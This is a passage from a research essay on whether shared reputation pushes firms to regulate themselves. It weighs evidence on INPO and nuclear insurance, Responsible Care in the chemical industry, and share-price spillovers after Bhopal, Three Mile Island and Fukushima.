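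One likely reason is that operators paid into the pool only after an accident, so another operator's carelessness cost them nothing until then. The sums were also modest. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, put the total that the Act required at about $660 million. Split among roughly 100 reactors, the full amount would have been less than $7 million each. The modifications that followed Three Mile Island cost around $50 million per plant, so an operator stood to lose more from the response to a rival's accident than from its share of the victims' claims.

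After the accident, the industry established Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. NEIL covers damage to a member's own plant, decontamination and the cost of interrupted power, so one operator's carelessness can cost the others money. It requires policyholders to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, and as of 2011 none had ever left. NEIL may look at INPO's grades and charges lower premiums for plants with good ones.

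Trout contrasts NEIL with American Nuclear Insurers, which sold operators liability cover before 1979 but was not owned by them, and suggests that mutual insurers may be better at getting firms to deal with a risk they share. NEIL also solves two of the problems with voluntary schemes. It makes leaving INPO expensive, and a bad grade costs an operator money even if the public never hears of it.

These incentives did not prevent the trouble at Peach Bottom. Pate's letter shows that in November 1984, at NEIL's request, Philadelphia Electric instructed INPO to send the insurer every evaluation of its nuclear units. NEIL was therefore entitled to see the poor reports that followed, yet operators were still sleeping on shift in 1987. A higher premium does little to deter a company that can absorb it or recover it from customers.

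### Did INPO make the plants safer?

US plants improved greatly after INPO's founding. In the early 1980s the typical plant generated 63 percent of the electricity it could have produced by running constantly at full power (its capacity factor). By the 2000s the figure was above 91 percent. Automatic shutdowns at the typical plant fell from seven a year to none, and workers' collective exposure to radiation fell to about a sixth of its earlier level. These figures come from testimony by INPO's chief executive, and INPO has an interest in taking credit for the improvement. A more basic problem is that every operator joined, so there are no American non-members to compare with the members.

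The United States has not had another accident like Three Mile Island, but that is weaker evidence of improved safety than it sounds. A member of the NRC said in 1985 that the agency put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50 percent, according to *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* by POGO, a group that investigates government agencies. Even if that risk had never fallen, the industry would have had about a one-in-four chance of going the next forty years without a severe accident.

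In 1998, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect on US nuclear plants. Camacho reports that they found INPO's safety work also led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. Such a model can show how better practices raise output, but not what operators would have done without INPO.

The finding also complicates the case for shared fate. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so a plant with seven a year would lose $70 million. A practice that prevents most of these shutdowns for less than they would have cost pays for itself. A sensible operator would adopt it whether or not it cared about the industry's reputation, so it is not a costly practice in the sense used here. Similarly, Blandford and May found that after accidents, operators more often carried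 out the lessons that made their plants run more efficiently, such as better operating procedures, than those that required immediate spending against an uncertain disaster, such as flood defences. INPO's record is therefore better evidence that peers can spread good management than that they can make each other accept a lasting loss.

#### New rules and experience

Federal rules probably explain part of the improvement, and no one has cleanly separated their effect from INPO's. But the rules left gaps. POGO counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that at least 62 plants had not made by the mid-1990s, some of them for problems the NRC had declared resolved as early as 1978. The NRC's current chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's inspections are far more intrusive than anything the NRC does. Nieh has reason to praise INPO, because the NRC plans to do fewer inspections itself.

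Operators would also have learned from experience. Good performance did not depend on INPO. In the mid-1980s, INPO found that US plants lagged behind those in Germany, France, Japan and Switzerland, according to Stoneturn Consultants, citing Rees's book. It then used those countries' results to raise its standards for members. INPO may have helped American operators catch up sooner, but the comparison suggests that they could have improved just by imitating foreign plants.

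#### Monopolies and markets

One possible reason utilities had tolerated so many expensive shutdowns is that they were monopolies. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, explains that regulators set such a utility's prices to give it a return on the capital it has prudently invested. Its profit does not depend on how efficiently it runs its plants, so managers can neglect them. Customers may also pay for a utility's mistakes. During the Peach Bottom shutdown, officials petitioned the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987) to stop Philadelphia Electric from charging customers for the extra cost of replacement power.

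This explanation could be tested after states began to deregulate electricity in the late 1990s and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. The new owners sold power at market prices and lost revenue whenever a reactor stopped. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares the change in safety at these reactors with the change at the reactors that utilities kept. This comparison removes the effect of anything that improved all plants equally, including new federal rules and most of INPO's work.

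Hausman found that safety had, if anything, improved under the new owners, though some officials had feared they would cut corners. The reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation, although such events are so rare that the estimates are imprecise. Generation also rose by 10 percentage points after the sales, according to work by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram that Hausman cites. Hausman suggests that the new owners improved management and maintenance because they had so much to lose from a shutdown.

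Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, later corrected what they saw as errors in data and method, and found a much smaller effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a comment on their paper in the same volume. Even Lei and Tsai's figures, however, show no sign that the profit motive made the plants less safe.

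The sales cannot explain improvements made before the late 1990s or at plants that utilities never sold. But they suggest that the profit motive can produce some of the improvement that people attribute to peer pressure. Hausman warns against relying on that motive alone, because the law limits an owner's liability for a catastrophe and an owner about to close a plant may skip repairs. The incentive also depends on a regulator with the power to shut down an unsafe plant, which INPO had needed at Peach Bottom too.

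Deregulation also let some operators benefit from each other's troubles. When one generator shuts down, others in the same market may sell more power or charge higher prices. But no operator had left INPO by 2010. A peer scheme can therefore last even when some members gain from others' troubles, at least when insurance makes leaving expensive.

### Davis-Besse and the argument over secrecy

In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant that had narrowly avoided a similar accident before Three Mile Island, found a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. By then, INPO had been inspecting US plants for more than two decades. According to Stoneturn Consultants, the NRC, congressional auditors and the operator all concluded that the plant and the NRC could have prevented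 the near disaster by following established procedures.

Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear specialist and critic of the industry, argues that INPO failed too. INPO's standards are higher than the NRC's, so a plant that falls below the NRC's must already have fallen below INPO's. If INPO enforced its standards effectively, it would correct the decline before the NRC needed to act. Lochbaum points to outages of more than a year at Davis-Besse and the D. C. Cook plant in Michigan, and to a long recovery at Palo Verde in Arizona.

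This is a demanding test, since no inspectorate catches everything, and INPO's chief executive conceded in 2010 that a series of errors can still combine to cause a major event. Lochbaum's list also includes only failures, so a plant that INPO rescued in time would not appear on it. But outsiders cannot count those successes as long as INPO's reports are secret.

Some of the strongest calls for openness came from people sympathetic to INPO. In 1985 a review by industry leaders under Lee Sillin, a former utility chairman, recommended that INPO publicly name the excellent plants and those that needed special attention. The industry accepted every recommendation except this one. In 1992 the National Research Council proposed naming chronic poor performers and threatening them with the loss of their insurance. Stoneturn Consultants take a similar view, but think the owners should publish the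 findings themselves.

INPO replies that its inspectors need candour. Staff are more likely to admit a mistake if it will not appear in the newspapers, and a plant manager may let a competitor's engineer look around more freely. Blandford and May defend the arrangement as a good balance between transparency and privacy, because the grades are secret but results about operating procedures are public. The NRC also reviews INPO's plant assessments for anything it has missed.

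Secrecy also keeps the public from telling good operators from bad ones, which preserves the shared reputation that gives good operators a reason to help the bad ones. Neither side stresses this effect. If INPO published its grades, the best operators could distance themselves from a failing plant instead of sending engineers to fix it. But the plant's owner would face pressure from customers, investors and politicians as well as from its peers. Peach Bottom is some evidence for publishing grades, since Austin resigned within days of INPO's criticism becoming public.

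After Davis-Besse, INPO and the NRC paid more attention to safety culture, meaning the values and habits that lead people to put safety ahead of competing goals. At a Senate hearing in 2004, the NRC's chairman, Nils Diaz, opposed a regulation on safety culture because it would draw the agency into managing the plants. The NRC published a policy statement in 2011, but the National Research Council notes that the statement contains no specific requirements. INPO, by contrast, can criticize an executive's attitude, as Pate did at Peach Bottom, without having to prove that anyone broke a rule.

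### Do new reactor developers need INPO?

By April 2026, dozens of companies were trying to deploy new kinds of reactor, many of them startups founded by Silicon Valley entrepreneurs. The US Department of Energy had chosen some for a pilot programme that aimed to get reactors running by July 4. Camacho found that only one of nine participating companies, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

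Of the others, Oklo hoped to join the programme as early as that year, and three companies said some form of membership was possible. Jimmy Glotfelty, an adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the three, said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not yet decided how to oversee very small commercial reactors. Place admitted that INPO had developed around large conventional plants and said it was inviting newcomers to help shape its approach. Eleven suppliers had already joined, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies.

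Place argues for joining INPO on the old ground that nuclear companies are hostages of each other, so a divided industry puts all of its members at risk. Newcomers have less reason to accept this argument than the utilities had in 1979. Most have never built a reactor and are focused on getting one to work. Morris told Camacho that they have not seen how INPO made existing plants more reliable, and are likely to regard it as more red tape. They may also believe that the public will distinguish their small new designs from the older plants. If the public does not, an accident at a newcomer would hurt the established operators, even though they had no influence over that company.

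The NRC was cutting back its oversight at the direction of the White House, and Nieh justified a plan for fewer inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. These cutbacks make safety depend more on INPO just as some developers are staying out of it. The plan also assumes that peer pressure can replace some of the regulator's work, but at Peach Bottom peer pressure depended on the regulator's power to keep the plant closed. Insurers may still get these developers to join, since they use INPO's practices to help decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

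## Plant-level statistics: chemical firms after Bhopal

Researchers can compare members with non-members in the chemical industry, but not in nuclear power, where every US operator joined INPO. Only about a tenth of US chemical firms took part in Responsible Care, and since 1987 the government has collected figures on the toxic chemicals that larger plants release. Researchers have found no sign in these figures that members cut pollution faster than other firms, and some estimates suggest that membership made them pollute more. The evidence that the scheme prevented accidents in its early years is better, though still uncertain.

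### From a Canadian pledge to an American code

In the early 1980s Dow Canada surveyed people living at different distances from its plants. Those within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, while those farther away judged it by the industry as a whole. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, describe how Dow and other large companies concluded that their own good conduct would not protect them. The Canadian trade association had written a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979, but by 1983 only a dozen members had agreed to sign it, and several others had refused, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might hold them to it after an accident. In 1984, the year of Bhopal, the association made signing a condition of membership.

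The association then expanded the statement into six codes with 152 elements, covering a chemical's life from research to waste disposal. Twelve unpaid outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates, reviewed each draft, usually six or seven times. The association also raised its dues significantly to pay for the scheme.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the US trade association now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989. Over the previous decade, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 percent. The association required all of its roughly 180 members, which made most of the industry's output, to accept ten principles and six codes. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that the codes required firms to have certain procedures but not to achieve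 particular results. The pollution code required continuing reductions in waste without saying how large, so a firm could comply by, for example, using less office paper.

Each company graded its own progress in a yearly report signed by its chief executive, at first with no deadline. Only a consultant who added up the results knew how any individual member was doing, according to Nash (2002) in *Industry Codes of Practice*. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the scheme's first decade. According to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox doubted that such a programme could work, since it cost members little and had no means of enforcement.

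Outsiders had trouble getting even the information that the scheme required members to make public. In 1992 campaigners telephoned 192 members' plants and asked nine questions about safety and environmental policies covered by that requirement. Only about a tenth of the plants answered all nine, according to figures in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). When the campaigners tried again in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the required information.

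### Pressure without penalties

Members put some pressure on each other. The association held thousands of meetings a year and believed that embarrassment was its most effective tool. Citing the federal commission on the 2010 BP oil spill, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran report in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* that chief executives of leading firms pressed those who were not complying at quarterly regional meetings. Canadian companies had similar regional groups, and their association asked one member to leave for not doing the required work with the public.

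The American association became firmer in 1996, when it gave members until the end of 1999 to put every practice in place and began telling a committee of its board which companies were behind. Board members and staff then contacted those companies, and Nash reports that some apparently resigned rather than improve. One board member had described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and circulate the list among them.

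The association also offered help to members that were progressing slowly. There is less evidence that large companies helped small ones directly. King and Lenox suggest that a company like DuPont has so much to lose from the industry's bad reputation that it might share its technology with weaker rivals, but they offer this as a theoretical possibility and do not report a case.

Large companies were tougher on the businesses they traded with. Nash describes research on 16 mid-sized members in 1995. All 16 had begun to audit the carriers that moved their chemicals, several trained their distributors, and a handful dropped distributors that did not meet their standards. The distributors' own trade association had started a code in 1991, partly in response to manufacturers' questions. It expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to cooperate with an outside check of their policies, and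 later expelled nine more for refusing inspections of their premises.

These expulsions show that a trade association can enforce a code when its members' business depends on complying. Distributors needed manufacturers to supply them, and a common inspection spared them a separate audit by every supplier. A manufacturer could not use supply as leverage over a rival manufacturer, even though the rival's accidents could damage its reputation as badly as a distributor's.

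### Did members cut pollution faster?

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Members owned roughly a third of the plants. To measure pollution, the researchers weighted each plant's reported releases of 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that level.

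Firms whose plants were dirtier than normal were more likely to be members of the scheme, as adverse selection would predict, since they had good reason to hide behind a shared reputation. Large firms, firms with well-known names and firms that made little besides chemicals were also more likely to be members, and all of these had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

Members then improved their scores more slowly than non-members. This result is uncertain because members may have differed from other firms in ways the data do not record. For example, they may have reported their releases more honestly in 1990, or already made the cheapest cuts. King and Lenox therefore ran a second analysis that removed any fixed differences between firms, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. But this analysis can detect an effect only from the few firms that joined or left during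 the period, so it might easily miss a real effect. King and Lenox are cautious about saying that membership did harm, and more confident that it did not speed up improvement.

They also found that pollution across the industry fell faster after 1990 than before, but that the acceleration came from firms outside Responsible Care. One possible reason is that the scheme led campaigners and officials to concentrate on non-members. If so, it helped reduce non-members' pollution, but a comparison of members with non-members would count that reduction against it.

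#### Allowing for who joins

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to account for which companies choose to join by using an instrument, something that affects whether a company joins but has no direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied. Suppose local officials in New Jersey force Dow to clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway, but the order has no direct effect on Dow's plant in Louisiana. If companies in this position join more often, and their other plants then become cleaner, membership is a likely cause.

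This working paper applied the method to 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms, using data from 1988 to 2001. Its main measure was toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. It found no reduction at members' plants compared with similar plants owned by non-members. The likely range for the effect was from a 2 percent decrease to a 12 percent increase, so any reduction was probably small. Separate estimates for different years put pollution at members' plants 7 to 9 percent higher in some periods, but these estimates were only weakly significant.

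The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants, and its results were less favorable to members. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, at a time when pollution at the average plant was falling by 4 percent a year. Counting total pollution instead of pollution per employee explains little of the difference between versions, because the published increase per employee was almost as large, at 15.1 percent. The larger sample and a change in the instruments are more likely reasons. The result changed so much between versions that it is weak evidence for any particular figure, but neither version found that members became cleaner.

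The working paper suggests that joining an environmental scheme could make a plant dirtier if officials then watch it less closely, or if the company treats membership as a substitute for cutting pollution. The study could not test either explanation.

### Did members have fewer accidents?

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favourable result on safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). The paper covers 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2001. These plants had 304 workplace accidents that killed at least one person or sent at least three to hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 accidents a year for every 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But members also tended to own larger plants in more polluting lines of business, where accidents may be more likely whoever owns the plant.

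To allow for this, they used the share of a firm's pollution made up of hazardous air pollutants as an instrument. Federal rules already required companies to cut these pollutants, so joining required little extra of a firm that released a lot of them. Equipment that burns or absorbs these pollutants does not stop a worker from falling or a tank from exploding, so it should not affect accidents directly. By this estimate, membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a reduction of 69 percent.

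This estimate is probably too high. It was significant only at the 10 percent level, and it conflicts with another result in the same study, an estimated reduction of 5.75 per 100 plants in accidents that involved dangerous processes or breaches of rules related to the codes. These accidents are a subset of all accidents, so both estimates can be right only if membership caused nearly three additional accidents of other kinds per 100 plants, but members had only about 0.4 of those per 100 plants. The researchers also compared members' plants directly with similar plants outside the scheme and found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 30 percent. That is easier to believe, though the method can adjust only for differences that appear in the data.

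The benefit may also have faded. When Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010, they found no significant difference in accidents between members and non-members. Either the scheme helped mainly in its early years or other firms had caught up.

#### Why safety might improve when pollution does not

A company can prevent some accidents cheaply if its managers pay attention to safety. Responsible Care made chief executives sign a yearly report and answer to their peers, and workers had their own reasons to cooperate. Fewer accidents also mean lower insurance costs and fewer lawsuits. Cutting pollution usually means buying equipment or redesigning a process, and since some of the chemicals were unregulated, a company might get no return on that spending. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran use this difference to explain how Responsible Care could improve safety without reducing pollution.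 Managers may also have cared more about the safety codes because the industry had adopted them in response to Bhopal.

If this explanation is right, Responsible Care worked where the practice largely paid for itself but failed where it was costly. The pollution studies are therefore the stronger test of whether shared reputation can make firms accept a lasting loss, and in those studies Responsible Care did not get firms to do so.

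The accident figures also do not establish whether the scheme made another Bhopal less likely. Most of the accidents they cover killed or injured people at work, and catastrophes that kill thousands of people living nearby are too rare to study this way.

### What the industry's own figures can show

The Canadian association reported that its members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 percent between 1992 and 1999 while increasing production. It also reported fewer workplace injuries and transport accidents. Moffet and colleagues accept the improvement but give several reasons for it besides Responsible Care, including government reporting rules and legal limits on some chemicals. Officials and environmental advocates they interviewed agreed with the industry that Responsible Care had helped spread the cuts beyond a few leading companies. But the association's members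 accounted for more than 90 percent of Canadian chemical capacity, so there were few non-members to compare them with.

Toxicity-weighted emissions across the US chemical industry fell by nearly half in the decade that King and Lenox studied. It would have been misleading for an industry association to claim credit for that fall, because non-members were improving at least as fast as members.

Simply comparing members' averages with everyone else's does not solve the problem, as the results of the two studies by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger show:

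| Measure | Members' plants | Other plants | After allowing for differences between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in air pollution per employee | 11.8% | 2.6% | No detectable benefit from membership |
| Serious accidents a year per 100 plants | 1.59 | 1.12 | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer because of membership |

The scheme looks good on pollution and bad on accidents in the unadjusted figures, but the adjusted figures show the opposite on both. Members' plants released about three times as much toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee as other plants, so they had more to cut, and a few very dirty plants can dominate an average. A trade association's safety record can mislead even if all its data are accurate, because it may leave out what similar firms did without the scheme.

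### Expulsions and outside inspectors

King and Lenox attributed Responsible Care's poor results to its lack of penalties. In 2003, Lenox and Nash tested this by comparing four trade association schemes, using data on more than 4,000 US firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Lenox reports that dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the schemes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The schemes that avoided adverse selection had expelled members for not complying, and the others had not.

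That fits the theory, but four schemes are too few to show that expulsion made the difference, and the schemes also differed in other ways. For example, membership of the textile scheme was optional, and Nash says it appealed to firms supplying clothing brands that had their own environmental codes. Those firms had a reason to be clean whether or not the scheme expelled anyone. Lenox presents the link with expulsion as speculation.

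The American chemical association introduced a voluntary check on members in the mid-1990s. A team that included managers from other chemical companies and at least one local resident interviewed a member's staff and walked around its plant. The team checked whether the member had a system for meeting the codes, such as a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether it worked. About half the members had been checked by July 2000. Each member owned the report on its own check and decided who could read it.

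In 2002 the association agreed to make outside certification compulsory. From 2005, independent auditors had to inspect each company's headquarters and some of its plants, and every member had to complete a first round by the end of 2007. Members then had to renew their certification every three years.

Andrew King believes academic research helped bring this about. In an article for the Tuck School of Business, he writes that the industry first resisted the findings, then changed the scheme's leadership, brought in outside checks and designed a system for disciplining companies that did not comply. He adds that a federal report credited the research with a direct role.

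There were other reasons for the change. By 2002 government rules covered 75 percent of the activities in the original scheme, up from 13 percent in 1988, according to figures cited by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*. Membership in Responsible Care was therefore less and less informative about a company, and some members had begun to distance themselves from it. In 1999 two important customers, Ford and General Motors, also told their main suppliers to get certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The association tried to persuade them that Responsible Care was just as good, but Ford insisted on an independent audit.

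Two studies found no clear effect from adding certification to the scheme. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no discernible effect on emissions, although their 2013 draft had reported a decrease. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same kind of comparison for 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

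Certification may have had a modest benefit that these results missed, since serious accidents are rare and a small effect would be hard to detect. But there is a plausible reason it did little: auditors certified that a company had a system for setting goals and tracking its progress, and did not require it to reach any particular level of emissions. Even an honest auditor could therefore do little to make a company reduce its emissions.

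King's view of the scheme has varied. The article that describes the reforms also mentions 2005 research that found members were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But in the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, King says the scheme neither attracted more responsible firms nor made its members improve, and worries that the public and regulators may trust such schemes too much.

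### Why the nuclear scheme seems to have done better

A nuclear operator that left INPO risked losing its insurance, whereas a chemical company that left its trade association lost some services but could keep making chemicals. Because members could leave so easily and the association depended on their dues, it had to be careful about pressing them. As King and Lenox point out, it could also protect its members by improving the industry's image instead of its conduct.

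The number and variety of firms also mattered. INPO dealt with about a hundred reactors, which did the same job in broadly similar ways, and every operator was a member. Responsible Care's members made everything from industrial gases to synthetic fibres, and more than a thousand other chemical firms did not belong. Even a perfect scheme could not have stopped one of those firms from having the next accident.

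INPO's inspectors could also observe its members' practices directly, while Responsible Care relied for years on companies' own reports. Outsiders could see more of the results in the chemical industry than in nuclear power, because the law required chemical plants to report their toxic releases. These figures helped researchers discover that Responsible Care was failing, but a chief executive could not use them to find out which rival was neglecting its safety valves.

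INPO was backed by a regulator that could close a plant. Chemical companies also faced government inspectors, but the pollution code went further than the law, and no regulator could punish a company for missing a target it had set for itself. Nuclear operators also had less reason than chemical companies to undercut each other, because most were still monopolies during INPO's first two decades.

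However, the lack of sanctions cannot be the whole explanation. Responsible Care had the same members, meetings and weak penalties when it dealt with accidents as when it dealt with pollution, but it seems to have reduced accidents. Members had to give up less to prevent accidents than to cut pollution. INPO mostly asked operators for improvements that also kept their reactors running, so it may have had an easier task as well as stronger sanctions.

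The contrast between the schemes may also be partly due to differences in the evidence. The American chemical industry improved over a long period too, and Responsible Care would probably have got the credit if every firm had been a member, as in the nuclear industry.

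## Stock market studies of how one accident hurts other firms

Share prices are the quickest measure of what one firm's accident costs its rivals. The change in a rival's share price reflects the harm investors expect the accident to do to the rival, minus what they expect it to gain from its competitor's trouble. Most studies of Three Mile Island, Bhopal and Fukushima found that other firms lost value, but usually only a few percent, and sometimes only for a few weeks.

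### How an event study works

Share prices move every day for reasons that have nothing to do with an accident. An *event study* tries to remove those other movements in three steps:

1. Use data from before the accident to estimate how the share normally moves with the market. The usual formula is: expected return = *α* + *β* × market return. Here *β* is the share's typical response to a 1 percent move in the market, and *α* is its typical return when the market is flat.
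2. Subtract the expected return from the actual return on each day after the accident. The difference is the *abnormal return*. Add up the abnormal returns over several days.
3. Compare the total with the share's ordinary unexplained fluctuations, to judge whether it could be chance.

Kalra, Henderson and Raines (1995), in *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster*, applied this method to US chemical companies. For the group that used isocyanates, the family of chemicals that leaked at Bhopal, *β* was 0.83 and *α* was about zero. If the market fell 1 percent in a day, the formula would predict a 0.83 percent fall in the group's shares. If the shares actually fell 1.33 percent, the abnormal return would be −0.5 percent.

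The group's abnormal returns in the first week of trading after the leak were:

| Date (1984) | Abnormal return | Abnormal return ÷ its standard error |
|---|---|---|
| December 3 | −0.4% | −0.84 |
| December 4 | −0.5% | −1.01 |
| December 5 | −0.4% | −0.90 |
| December 6 | −0.5% | −1.11 |
| December 7 | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| Whole week | −1.9% (before rounding) | −1.73 |

The last column divides each day's result by the size of a typical chance fluctuation. Researchers usually want a figure above about 2 or below about −2, and no single day comes close. Four losses in a row are harder to dismiss as chance. To combine the days, Kalra and colleagues added the five figures and divided by the square root of five, which gives −1.73. Chance alone would produce a result at least that large, in either direction, about one time in twelve.

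### Bhopal

Union Carbide lost about 26 percent of its value that week. Chemical companies that used isocyanates lost 1.9 percent and those that did not lost 1.2 percent, and the two estimates were about equally uncertain. By early January both groups had recovered completely, while Union Carbide was still down by about 26 percent. Kalra and colleagues suggest that investors sold the other companies' shares partly because they did not yet know how bad the news was, and bought them back as the facts became clearer.

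*Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value* (Blacconiere and Patten, 1994) also found that other chemical companies lost value after Bhopal. The loss was smaller for companies that had disclosed more about their environmental affairs in financial reports before the leak. Investors therefore distinguished between chemical companies, which they would not have done if the industry had a single shared reputation. They may have thought the more open companies were safer, or just better prepared for new regulation.

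These results are firmer evidence of a spillover than the anecdotes Lenox had to rely on, but they suggest the spillover was small. A loss of 1 or 2 percent that disappears within a month would not justify much spending on a rival's safety.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Researchers disagree about how the Three Mile Island accident affected utilities' share prices. *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster on Nuclear and Alternative Energy* (Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer, 2012) summarizes the earlier studies. *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) used daily share prices of US utilities and found significant losses, which were larger at companies with heavy commitments to nuclear power. Hill and Schneeweis (1983) used monthly prices and found significant losses at nuclear utilities in the month of the accident and the month after, but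 not at utilities without nuclear plants.

Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983), in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, found almost no effect on other companies. They followed 17 utilities that operated nuclear plants and 28 that had no stake in one, for 60 weeks before and after the week of the accident. Abnormal returns in both groups stayed around zero. The plant's owner, General Public Utilities, had a cumulative abnormal return of −122 percent after a year. (The total can pass −100 percent because the method adds weekly returns instead of compounding them.)

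But when Chen and colleagues allowed for changes in each share's riskiness, even the owner's loss was no longer statistically significant. Within six weeks of the accident, the owner had cut its dividend and told shareholders it faced bankruptcy without government help. A test that cannot detect the owner's loss could easily miss smaller losses at other firms. The long window also makes a sharp early fall harder to see, because it adds more than a year of unrelated news. The daily and monthly studies are therefore better evidence about the immediate reaction, and they suggest a spillover onto nuclear utilities.

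Bond investors also reacted to Three Mile Island. Ferstl and colleagues cite a study which found that they demanded a higher premium from all US electric utilities after the accident, with a larger increase for those with nuclear plants. This matters because the industry borrows heavily to build.

US utilities also lost value in the 20 days after Chernobyl, and those with nuclear plants lost more. The differences between Soviet and Western reactors did not fully protect their share prices.

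### Fukushima

Ferstl and colleagues compared four countries after an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima plant on March 11, 2011. They predicted shares' normal returns from three years of earlier data, allowing for differences in company size and valuation. They then added up each share's abnormal returns over the first five trading days, March 14 to 18.

| Country | Nuclear companies | Average abnormal return | Alternative energy companies | Average abnormal return |
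|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | −9.9% | 1 | +3.2% |
| Germany | 2 | −6.4% | 8 | +39.6% |
| France | 1 | −6.3% | 1 | +13.4% |
| United States | 19 | −3.2% | 7 | −0.5% |

The two American results were not statistically significant, and neither was the gain at the one Japanese alternative energy company. The French and German nuclear losses were significant only at the 10 percent level.

The Japanese average includes Tepco, which owned the plant. The other eight Japanese operators lost 3 percent that week, less than the French and German companies. Politics is a likely reason. On March 14 the German government announced that it would reconsider nuclear power and speed up its shift to alternative energy. Ferstl and colleagues conclude that investors expected new policies in France and Germany, but not in the United States. The spillover from an accident may therefore depend more on what a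 firm's own government is likely to do than on how closely the firm resembles the one at fault.

Share prices moved again a month later, for a clearer reason. On April 13, news emerged that the Japanese government might cap Tepco's liability and make other nuclear operators pay part of the compensation. Tepco's shares had an abnormal gain of 11.4 percent that day, while the other eight companies lost between 2.1 and 4.2 percent. Investors were reacting to a proposal that would make the other companies share Tepco's costs by law, whatever the public thought of those companies.

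### When other firms gain

The German solar companies in that sample gained an average of 53 percent in the week after Fukushima. Some of this was speculation, and German alternative energy shares lost part of their gains over the next month. But a rise makes sense, since customers and governments turning away from nuclear power need electricity from other sources.

Direct competitors can gain too. *The BP Oil Spill* cites a 1998 study by Patten and Nance, which found that other oil and gas companies gained value after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Yet Barnett and King quote an executive at the rival company Amoco, who complained that it would "have to live with the sins of our brothers". Executives may feel harmed by a competitor's accident even when investors expect their companies to profit from it. The effect can also vary between accidents in the same industry,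 as companies operating in US waters lost value after the BP spill of 2010.

A rival's recall can hurt a firm even when the two compete fiercely for customers. Barnett and King cite Jarrell and Peltzman's (1985) research on car recalls, which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that had issued the recall.

### Smaller accidents before and after Responsible Care

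Disasters are too rare to show whether an industry scheme reduces spillovers, so Barnett and King studied ordinary accidents. They searched newspaper archives and found 92 accidents at US chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000 that killed or injured someone and did not coincide with other major news about the company. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. After each accident, they measured the five-day abnormal returns of other companies with chemical operations, from a sample of 735.

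The company that had the accident lost about 1 percent of its value on average, and a worker's death cost it a further 2.6 percent. The loss to other companies with plants in the same line of business changed over time:

- Before Bhopal, an average accident cost them about 0.3 percent of their value.
- Between Bhopal and the adoption of Responsible Care in late 1989, it cost them about 1.1 percent.
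- After 1989, the loss was negligible.

In the late 1980s, an accident that injured three or four workers could cost rivals nearly as large a share of their market value as the company responsible typically lost. Dan Bishop, who handled environmental communication at Monsanto, said at the time that even a minor spill had become front-page news. Insurers also became warier. One broker said Bhopal had given them an excuse to refuse cover, even for chemical operations that posed no danger to the public.

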